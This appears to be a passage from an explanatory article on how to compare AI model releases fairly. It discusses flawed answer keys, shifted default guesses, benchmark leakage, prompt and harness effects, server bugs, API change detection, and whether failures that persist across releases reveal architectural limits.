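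Testers can remove ambiguous questions, as Vendrow and colleagues did, or accept every defensible answer. They can also rewrite the question to allow only one reading. In the carriage problem, the wording "each hour after that costs $30" would do this. If the model then answers $75, its earlier answer came from how it read the original sentence. If it still answers $105, the failure is the model's own error.

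### What reviewers and human baselines can settle

An independent reviewer solves the question without seeing the answer key or any model's answer. If the reviewer's answer differs from the key, a second person can decide between them. This can settle whether the key is right if the reviewers know the subject and have enough time, which could be hours for a typical FrontierMath problem.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Three experts had approved each task in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI's larger audit found the flaws. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with another group's on 100 mathematics questions and found one difference, where an expert in the other group had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A tester can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by including items with known errors. In such a test, Guo's annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but never rejected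 a correct one.

Language models are a risky substitute for human reviewers, because they can make the same mistakes as the models under test. Guo had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check images from ImageNet-A and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. This method caught one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had found.

Reviewers should also check some items that the models got right. If they correct only failures, scores can end up too high, because models keep credit for answers that matched wrong keys. Guo compared two corrections on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a classifier had failed to recognize. Adding the correct labels while still accepting the original ones raised the best model's accuracy by 8 points. Accepting only categories that were in the image raised it by 1 point, because 13% of the answers previously marked correct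 were now marked wrong.

A human baseline measures whether ordinary people choose the expected answer. It is most useful for everyday questions, such as the car wash question. For a difficult calculation, the majority can easily be wrong, so the baseline can't establish whether the answer key is right.

Judging an individual item requires several people to answer it, and ten are enough to be informative. If 80% of people would give the expected answer, the chance that fewer than five of ten readers give it is below 1%. Such a low result would therefore be good evidence that the answer key doesn't match the usual reading. At ten answers per question, thirty answers would be enough to check the three BrainBench questions.

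### Failures that remained after the clean-up

Cleaning a benchmark can also strengthen the evidence for a model's failures. Vendrow and colleagues found that almost every model still made mistakes on almost every platinum benchmark, except the simplest arithmetic sets. On the 274 remaining GSM8K problems, OpenAI's o1 at high reasoning effort made two errors and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o made seven. The models sampled their answers, so some of these errors might not recur.

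In one of the remaining Winograd questions, someone can't find a spoon and stirs their coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". The model has to decide whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. The answer is the coffee, but o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all chose the pen.

Vendrow and colleagues also generated new problems to check whether two of the failures were part of a pattern. In one, a model reads a passage and has to say which of two events happened second. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small answered with the earlier event in over 85% of the new examples. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes wrote the correct order just before giving the wrong answer, so a wrong answer key can't explain the failure.

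The second pattern appeared in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A school with 67 classrooms of 66 students each needs buses with 6 seats, so it needs

67 × 66 / 6 = 737 buses.

Claude calculated 737, then wrote that there can't be a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. It made this mistake more often when the answer had few divisors, and in 20% of new problems where the answer was prime. The models in these tests were all available by early 2025, so the results don't show whether later releases still make the same mistakes.

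## What else changes between releases besides the model's reasoning?

Even with a correct answer key and enough repeated runs, two releases can score differently because of factors that have little to do with their reasoning. A new release may guess differently when it is uncertain, or its training data may have included the questions. The tester may also use a different prompt, harness or server.

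### A changed default answer

In 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that GPT-4 had become worse, and a test with prime numbers seemed to confirm it. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June versions of the model whether numbers such as 17,077 are prime, and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 such numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

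All 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, and tested the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task and only their default guess had changed. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction.

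Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, so it did about as well as a program that always answers "no". (The paper prints 99.7%, but the two figures it adds are 49.9% and 48.8%.)

A drop of 33 points seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answers "no" to those and "yes" to everything else would score

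(100% + 67%) / 2 ≈ 84%

on the revised test, without trying any other factor. This matches the March result, although it doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way.

One real change in behavior was that the June version stopped writing out its reasoning. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. In March, the step-by-step instruction had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but in June it made no difference. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked GPT-4 how many "happy numbers" an interval contains. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1.) Its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its answers again became much shorter. The results show that the June version ignored an instruction that had helped the March version, but they don't show that it would have failed with a prompt that made it write out the steps.

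A changed default answer can also make a new release look better. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five GPT-3.5 models label texts as toxic or non-toxic. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised accuracy by an average of 11.8 points on general online comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on GitHub discussions. Only 4% of the comments were toxic, compared with 43% of the discussions. If the newer model had just become more reluctant to call a text toxic, its accuracy would have risen on the comments and fallen on the discussions. Ma and colleagues suggest that a new training method caused the differences, which is compatible with this explanation.

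Testers can detect a changed default by reporting accuracy separately for each right answer. For the prime-number test, they can also calculate

Pr[says "prime" | prime] − Pr[says "prime" | composite],

which is 0 for any constant answer and 1 for a perfect solver. If the March version still recognized 97.6% of the primes in the revised test, its value was 0.976 − 0.296 = 0.68, and the June version's was 0.024 − 0.002 = 0.02. On the harder composites that Narayanan and Kapoor chose, both versions would be close to 0.

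### Leaked questions and targeted repairs

A test question that leaks into training data can make the next release look better than it is. Epoch AI warns that Qwen3-Max-Instruct's results are probably contaminated in this way on *SimpleQA Verified*, a benchmark of 1,000 factual questions that Google adapted from an OpenAI benchmark.

The choice of questions can favor newer models even without a leak. The questions in the original benchmark were selected because they were difficult for GPT-4, so any later model had an advantage over it.

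When a test uses a single famous question, it is hard to tell why a failure has disappeared. Christopher Horrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II* reports informal tests of the car wash question in ordinary chat apps. DeepSeek's R1 answered "walk" in April 2026 and "drive" in May, after an update. Horrocks doesn't claim to know whether DeepSeek fixed the problem deliberately. The change could even be chance, since each result is a single run. Horrocks also notes that Claude models may pass because the question has influenced their training.

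A developer can also fix a failure by training the model on many problems of the same kind. The new release then does better on such problems, which is a real improvement but not evidence that it reasons better in general. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the original question, new variants of it, and problems of other kinds. If the model improves only on the original, it has probably memorized that question. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 always passed the original car wash question but not BrainBench's variants of it. Training on similar problems should also improve results on the variants, but not on the other problems.

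Testers can also keep questions private. A model often does better on a public set than on a private one, but this alone doesn't prove a leak because the private questions may be harder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, compared with a headline score of 7.8% on a different set. The difference between two releases is more informative:

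excess gain = (new − old on public items) − (new − old on private or fresh items).

If the old release scores 40% on both sets and the new one scores 80% on the public set and 60% on the private set, half of the 40-point public gain doesn't carry over to the private set. That would be good evidence of leakage, as long as the two sets contain the same kinds of problems.

If the questions are private, outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes, and testing a hosted model still means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Writing new variants for each comparison avoids the second problem, but they have to be equally difficult each time.

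### Prompts that help one release and hurt another

Ma and colleagues tested each of their five models with four prompts. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on the online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a short instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also included two examples. (The paper's text gives this rise as 5.1 points, but the accuracies it reports differ by 4.1.) A tester who used only one of these prompts would have reached a conclusion about the update that depended on which prompt it was. In the study, 55% of the updates helped some prompts and hurt others.

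The best prompt can change too. A detailed description of toxicity worked best on the comments for the four older models, but for the newest, the prompt with two examples beat it by 8.7 points. Reusing a prompt developed for the old release therefore tends to favor that release, and writing a new prompt for only the new release has the opposite bias. A tester can avoid both biases by running every prompt on every release, then comparing the releases on the same prompt or on the best prompt for each, with the best prompts chosen on a separate set of items.

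Adding even one instruction to a prompt can make scores from before and after the change incomparable. On August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began instructing models to give their single best guess on every SimpleQA Verified question and telling them that wrong answers carried no penalty. It chose the wording after testing nine instructions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models.

When given only the question, models differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Because Epoch AI's score is the share of all questions answered correctly, Haiku could not have scored above 18% even if it knew every answer. The new instruction lowered the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1% in the models Epoch AI retested.

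Epoch AI retired the scores it had measured without the instruction. Comparing an old release tested without it to a new release tested with it could have made the new one look more knowledgeable even if both knew the same amount. The new scores measure what a model can come up with when it has to guess, but not whether it admits that it doesn't know. Detecting an improvement in such admissions would require separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals from tests without the instruction.

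### Reasoning effort and the harness

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives two sets of scores for the same model. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of each game by playing it, and is scored on how few actions it needs compared with people. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
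|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The Standard harness provides the same minimal interface for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

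Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 points with the Provider Adapter, so a finding about effort from one harness doesn't apply to the other. The Provider Adapter also raised the score by more than 60 points with effort set to "none". The model should have had little hidden reasoning to keep at that setting, so retained reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

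Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored with the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW did too, and later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so the gain with the same harness is 54.9 points, not 92.1. The other 37.2 points come from testing Astra with a different harness.

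Sol would also have done better with OpenAI's features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their benchmark scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's claim that the harness matters. The Sol and Astra results come from different games, so they can't show how far apart the models would be if both used these features.

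ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. Even under equal conditions, a harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning may hold back OpenAI's models more than models that rely on visible notes, because OpenAI trains its models with that reasoning available. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels the conditions.

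Companies also change the harness in their own products, sometimes on the same day as the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes in its coding agent, Claude Code. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it released Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code together with an instruction to keep answers short.

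Further tests showed that the instruction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by 3% on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed it after four days. Someone who compared Opus 4.7's results from those four days with earlier results from Opus 4.6 could have blamed the new model for part of that drop. The three changes did not affect Anthropic's API, so comparing the models through the API with the same settings would have avoided them.

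### Different software under the same name

Even in an API, the same model name may not always refer to the same system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how server bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025 while the model names stayed the same. The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could exclude the most probable token when the software picked the next one.

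Suppose a model answers 90% of a benchmark correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. (Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were.) Its score would fall by 0.16 × 30 = 4.8 points if 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, but by only 0.24 points if 0.8% did. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly, it says, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model's ability to recover from mistakes, which injected-fault tests measure, can therefore hide a fault in the servers.

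Misrouting also makes repeated runs less informative. Once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If a tester repeats a question ten times in one session and gets ten wrong answers, all ten may come from the same routing error. Starting a new session for every run reduces this risk, and spreading the runs over several days helps average out short-lived faults.

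Researchers have developed cheap ways to detect such changes from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They requested one token of output along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method averages them over many requests. If a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ are the averages for token i in two periods, and n is the number of tokens observed, the difference between the periods is

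S = (|a₁₁ − a₂₁| + … + |a₁ₙ − a₂ₙ|) / n.

They counted a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This gave 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint has about a 19% chance of changing during a three-month comparison. The rate ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. The method doesn't show whether the company replaced the model or only changed the software or hardware it runs on, and none of the companies the researchers contacted confirmed the details of a change.

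Most endpoints don't provide log probabilities, so in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, an unchanged model sometimes outputs one and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it always outputs the same one.

They use five such prompts with three samples each. If the unchanged model picks each token half the time, all three samples for one prompt will match a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts in only about one in a thousand tests. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. According to a public changelog, one of these changes occurred because Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an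 entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. A tester who used the old name would have attributed the new model's answers to the old one.

With open-weight models, a tester can also run a copy and compare its responses with the API's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one API response per prompt and ranks it among several responses from the tester's copy. If the API is running the same model, every rank should be equally likely. The paper also considers companies that try to fool the test by recognizing unusual questions and using the genuine model only for those.

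Horrocks may have found another case of different names for the same system. In May 2026, he asked the car wash question once in each setting of OpenAI's chat app. With thinking switched off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word, ending with the claim that "walking is the clear winner". He repeated the test from a new account and got the same result.

This was an informal test with one question, and it doesn't show what caused the match. Four different models that sample their answers would be very unlikely to write identical text. The app may have used the same model for all four names, or returned a stored answer. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer through Microsoft's Copilot with thinking off, but Horrocks had added instructions to that prompt, so either the app or the wording could explain the difference. The match may be a single failure counted four times,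 so it is not good evidence that a failure persisted through four releases. Comparing the full text of the answers, as well as their correctness, would reveal such cases.

### Testing old and new releases together

The table lists what a tester should record in a comparison of releases, and which mistake each entry helps to prevent.

| What to record | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, company serving it, and time of each run | Blaming the model for a change in its servers |
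| Complete prompt, including any system instructions | Treating the effect of a new instruction as a change in ability |
| Reasoning effort, temperature and output limit | Comparing a release that reasons at length with one that barely reasons |
| Harness version, tools, and what it keeps from earlier steps | Crediting the model with help from the software around it |
| Right answers, wrong answers, refusals and technical errors, counted separately | Mistaking caution or a crash for ignorance |
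| Accuracy for each right answer | Mistaking a new default guess for a gain or loss in skill |
| How and when the tester chose the items, and when they became public | Mistaking leakage or biased selection for progress |
| Versions of the answer key and the grader | Treating a change in grading as a change in the model |
| Full text of every response | Counting one stored answer as several failures |

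These records show which conditions changed, but not how much each change affected the score. To measure that, the tester has to run the old release again alongside the new one. Suppose the old release scored 70% in spring and the new one scores 82% today. The tester first regrades the old release's stored answers with today's answer key, which gives 73%, and then runs the old release again under today's conditions, which gives 76%. The apparent gain of 12 points then splits into

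3 (grading) + 3 (test conditions and servers) + 6 (new release) = 12.

Both releases should get the same items, prompts, tools and limits, with a new session for each run. The tester should mix their runs in random order over several days, so that temporary server problems affect both about equally. Each release also needs enough runs per item to keep sampling noise from being mistaken for a difference between releases.

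If the harness or prompt might favor one release, the tester can run both releases with both versions of it. With two releases, two harnesses, 200 items and five runs of each combination, this takes 4,000 runs. The results show whether the new release is better with both harnesses or only with the one that suits it. Including a set of fresh items would help detect leakage.

The tester can also test an open-weight model on their own hardware, keeping its weights and software fixed. If its score changes between two rounds of testing, something in the test must have changed. This check can't detect changes on another company's servers, so the tester should also run one of the cheap detection methods before and after the comparison.

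This design works only while both releases are available. Four of the five models that Ma and colleagues studied already had retirement dates when they wrote their paper. Once a company withdraws the old release, a tester can still regrade its stored answers, but can no longer separate the effect of the new model from the effect of changed test conditions.

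## Does a failure that survives several releases show a lasting limit?

Suppose five successive releases all answer 10 to the library problem, and the tester has run each one many times, checked the answer key and kept the test conditions the same. The failure is then real, but it could support very different claims. The table lists four of them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
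|---|---|
| These releases fail this item | Repeated runs, a verified answer key and matching test conditions |
| They fail this class of problem | Similar failures on fresh variants |
| The usual way of training leaves the failure in place | Similar failures in models from other developers, whatever the prompt, harness or reasoning effort |
| The architecture can't avoid the failure | A proof, or repeated failure of training aimed at the problem, in many models with that architecture |

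A network's architecture is its layout, as opposed to the weights it learns. Almost all large language models are transformers, an architecture that relies on attention. A record of past releases can't establish on its own that no transformer can reliably solve a class of problem, because it covers only the kinds of training that companies have tried. A single transformer that reliably solves such problems would refute the claim.

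### A limit of the architecture or the training objective

Song and colleagues count weak working memory among the fundamental failures, which they usually trace to the architecture. In this failure, earlier information in a text interferes with the recall of later updates. They cite two proposed causes, overly dispersed attention in complex tasks and next-token training that favors familiar patterns over deliberate reasoning. Their best evidence for a purely architectural cause is that a transformer normally processes each token using only the tokens before it, which can bias it toward certain positions in the text whatever the training data contain. They also note that biases removed in one context often return in another, as one would expect if training had only hidden a deeper limit.

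A failure that appears across many tasks doesn't have to come from the architecture, because models also share training data and objectives. Song and colleagues trace some biases to human writing and human raters, and their remedies include fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting, which leave the architecture unchanged. So a failure that is fundamental in their sense can still be avoidable. *Embers of Autoregression* provides better evidence for a limit of the training objective. McCoy and colleagues predicted the effect of likelihood from the objective before they tested for it, and they later found it again in o1.

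Dziri and colleagues made a stronger claim in *Faith and Fate* (2023). As *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) summarizes it, experiments with multiplication and similar tasks suggested that language models lack the expressive power to compute compositional functions, which apply simpler functions one after another.

Raju and Netrapalli reply that writing out intermediate steps provably increases what a transformer can compute. They attribute errors on long, repetitive tasks to small inaccuracies in attention, which add up until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on the length of the task c, a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which errors can plausibly go. For q = 2 it simplifies to

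accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, the model is right 98% of the time at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The model works the same way at every length, even though its accuracy seems to collapse. A release with a quarter of the noise would be as accurate on tasks twice as long.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most results well but failed completely in one case. The good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, because a version of the formula in which the inaccuracies are unrelated to each other fits about as well. It does show that a steep drop is compatible with a limit that recedes as models become more precise.

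### A gap that nobody has targeted

A failure can also last because no developer has trained a model to avoid it. Results in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) indirectly support this explanation, though the paper doesn't argue for it. Deveci and Ataman collected results on 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their own models. On 27 of these, at least one company's models had reached 80%. The other 25 included 15 from 2025, eight from 2024 and only two from before 2023. Failures therefore seem to shrink quickly once companies start reporting scores on benchmarks that measure them.

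However, companies choose which benchmarks to report, and they may avoid those on which they make little progress. Deveci and Ataman also point out that scores often fall when a harder benchmark of the same kind appears, and suggest that many gains are specific to one benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes on variants of the car wash question fit that pattern.

Outsiders rarely know what a company has trained its models on, so they usually can't tell whether anyone has tried to fix a failure. To test whether it has lasted because no one tried, they would have to train a model on such problems themselves, and the result would depend on their method. When Wu and colleagues trained small models to correct injected errors, the skill carried over poorly to errors that arose naturally, but a different method might have worked.

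### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The third explanation is that the test itself causes the failure. This was the central issue in a dispute that began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). A team at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and checked every move with a program.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The solver has to move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another puzzle was River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

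Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, their reasoning traces also started getting shorter, although the models were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

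Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiments had mostly measured their own design. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes

(2¹³ − 1) × 10 = 81,910 tokens,

which exceeds the limit of 64,000 tokens in the experiments. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. In River Crossing, puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but the program counted every response to them as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a puzzle is solvable only if k ≥ 4 or n ≤ 2k − 1, which allows at most five pairs when k = 3.

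Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas listing every move would take about 330,000. He acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and their main result still held. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which require 127 and 255 moves, well within the token limit. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. R1 also failed at eight disks with the temperature set to 0, and it solved 18.2% of those puzzles with normal sampling, so random sampling was not the main cause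 either.

Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit and suggests that the models stopped early. Stopping early could explain why a list of moves is incomplete, but not why it contains an illegal move.

The impossible puzzles were an artefact of the test and had the same effect as a wrong answer key. But Lawsen's program test supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. It shows that models can write an algorithm they may have memorized for a famous puzzle, not that they can carry out 255 moves without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure whether models could carry out the moves. Both results can therefore be right, and a record of persistent failures should state whether the model had to list the moves or write a program.

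Later studies disagree about what the collapse means. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report sharp drops on nine kinds of puzzle in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They reason that accuracy should decline gradually if a model follows an algorithm and abruptly if it matches patterns. But Raju and Netrapalli's formula produces a steep drop without any change in the model's method. Utsho and colleagues also define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, which exists even on a curve that falls gradually.

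One puzzle can also look like a harder limit than another because its solutions grow faster. Going from 5 disks to 10 lengthens the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution from 31 moves to 1,023. In Checkers Jumping, where n red and n blue pieces swap sides, raising n from 5 to 10 lengthens the shortest solution only from 35 moves to 120. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that this growth, the number of possible moves and how local the moves are together set a ceiling on what a sequence model can learn. The argument depends on errors compounding from move to move, so the ceiling should rise as models make fewer mistakes per move.

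### Why five failing releases are not independent evidence

Successive releases from one company usually share training data and methods, and sometimes one release starts from another's weights. If the shared data contain a gap or a common mistake, all the releases can fail for the same reason.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 42.3% in a collection of results from Hugging Face and 60% in another called HELM, both roughly double the baselines or higher. Two related Llama models, one of which extends the other's line to images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed. Some models with no known connection agreed at similarly high rates, including a Google model and one from the company Writer, which agreed on 99.87%.

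More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Newer releases tend to be more accurate, so their failures may be less independent than those of older ones.

Other studies found the same pattern across many models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have received about 23% of the answers. Its actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

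Some of this agreement may come from wrong answer keys, because models that answer a miskeyed question correctly also agree with each other.

A calculation illustrates how much a shared cause matters. Suppose a tester initially believes there is a 10% chance that an item reflects a lasting limit, which would make every release fail. Without such a limit, each release has a 50% chance of failing. If the releases are independent, all five fail by chance with probability 0.5⁵, or 1/32. After five failures, the probability of a lasting limit is

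0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/32) = 78%.

Now suppose that, without a lasting limit, there is a one-in-four chance that a gap in the shared training data makes every release fail. Otherwise, each release fails independently with probability 1/3. The overall chance that a given release fails is still 50%, but the chance that all five fail is now

1/4 + 3/4 × (1/3)⁵ = 0.253.

The probability of a lasting limit then rises only to

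0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.253) = 31%.

Even a hundred failing releases would leave the probability of a lasting limit at 31%, because the gap in the data explains a hundred failures as well as it explains five. Five failures in a second family of models would raise the probability to 63% if the two families had no cause in common. The agreement between apparently unrelated models suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

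### Tests that separate the explanations

Since more releases from the same family add little, a tester has to change something that the explanations disagree about.

| Test | If the failure disappears | If the failure remains |
|---|---|---|
| More reasoning effort | The old setting gave the model too little room to reason | More reasoning of the same kind doesn't solve the problem |
| Tools, such as running code | The model can set up the problem but carries out the steps unreliably | The model probably sets up the problem wrongly |
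| Training on such problems, then testing on fresh variants | The failure was probably an untargeted gap | A limit is more plausible, but the training may have been poor |
| Models of different descent | The cause is specific to one family's data or methods | The cause is more widely shared, or the item is flawed |

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed evidence on reasoning effort. A Petri net has places, which hold counters, and transitions, which take counters from some places and add counters to others. For example, a transition might take one counter each from places X and Y and add one to Z. It can't fire if X or Y is empty. In one task, the model has to count the different states the net can reach within a given number of firings. In another, it has to decide whether the net can reach a state where no transition can fire.

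The benchmark has 1,600 generated questions at each of three difficulty levels, and guessing would score about 25%. On the hardest level, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium effort, 59.8% at high and 77.8% at extra high. A tester who used only medium effort could have mistaken a nearly random score for a lasting limit. Claude Opus 5 rose from 58.1% at medium effort to 71.8% at high but gained nothing from extra high (71.7%). Because GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, the point where Claude Opus 5 stopped improving is not a limit for all language models.

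Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not replace the effort setting. On a quarter of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol with its internal reasoning switched off scored 25.7% with such a prompt and 24.2% without it. Writing the same nets in a more explicit format raised the average score of four models from 43.6% to 50.0%, so the format explains only a small part of their failures.

Koussios and colleagues also identified the first mistake in each of 2,960 wrong answers. Some mistakes concerned the transition rules, such as overlooking a connection, firing a transition that couldn't fire, or losing track of the counters. Others came from searching too few possibilities, drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole net, or counting the results incorrectly. As effort rose, the number of mistakes about transition rules stayed roughly stable, while the other kinds became less common. Extra reasoning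 seems to help models search and draw conclusions more than it helps them track a changing state.

However, the stable number doesn't show that these mistakes occurred at the same rate, because the sample included at most three wrong answers for each combination of model setting, difficulty, task and type of answer. On the hardest level, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 1,100 wrong answers at medium effort and 355 at extra high. Because of this limit, the sample could contain the same number of transition mistakes at both settings even if their true number had fallen by two thirds. GPT-5.6 Sol also did the final classification, and people did not check every case.

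Letting models use tools would be a good next test for these mistakes, because a short program can apply the transition rules exactly. If a model wrote such a program correctly but still misapplied the rules by hand, the problem would lie in carrying out the steps. This wouldn't show whether the cause was the architecture or the training. To find that out, someone would have to train a model extensively on transition rules and test it on new, larger nets.

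### Injecting correct and false steps into a persistent failure

A tester can also find where a persistent failure arises by injecting a correct step. In the library problem, the tester cuts each release's trace before the first sum and inserts "48 + 37 = 85". If the release now answers 12, it probably went wrong at the addition. If it still answers 10, the mistake probably comes later, although the model may have ignored the inserted sum and repeated its original error.

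The tester then inserts a false sum of 80, which leaves 55 books after the loan and leads to 11 boxes, so the tester can tell from the answer whether the model used it. The earlier example of 75 would be a poor choice because it leads to 10, the answer the releases already give. The table gives the most likely reading of several results.

| Answer after "85" | Answer after "80" | Most likely reading |
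|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | The model adds incorrectly and accepts the sum it is given |
| 12 | 12 | The model can correct a wrong sum but doesn't catch its own |
| 10 | 9, with a book left over | The model accepts the sum but later reads the box size as 6 |
| 10 | 10 | The model redoes the sum, then either repeats its usual mistake or goes wrong later |

In the last case, the tester can insert a correct later step, such as "60 books remain, and each box holds 5". If the model now answers 12, the tester can insert only the 60 and then only the box size to see which one leads the model to that answer.

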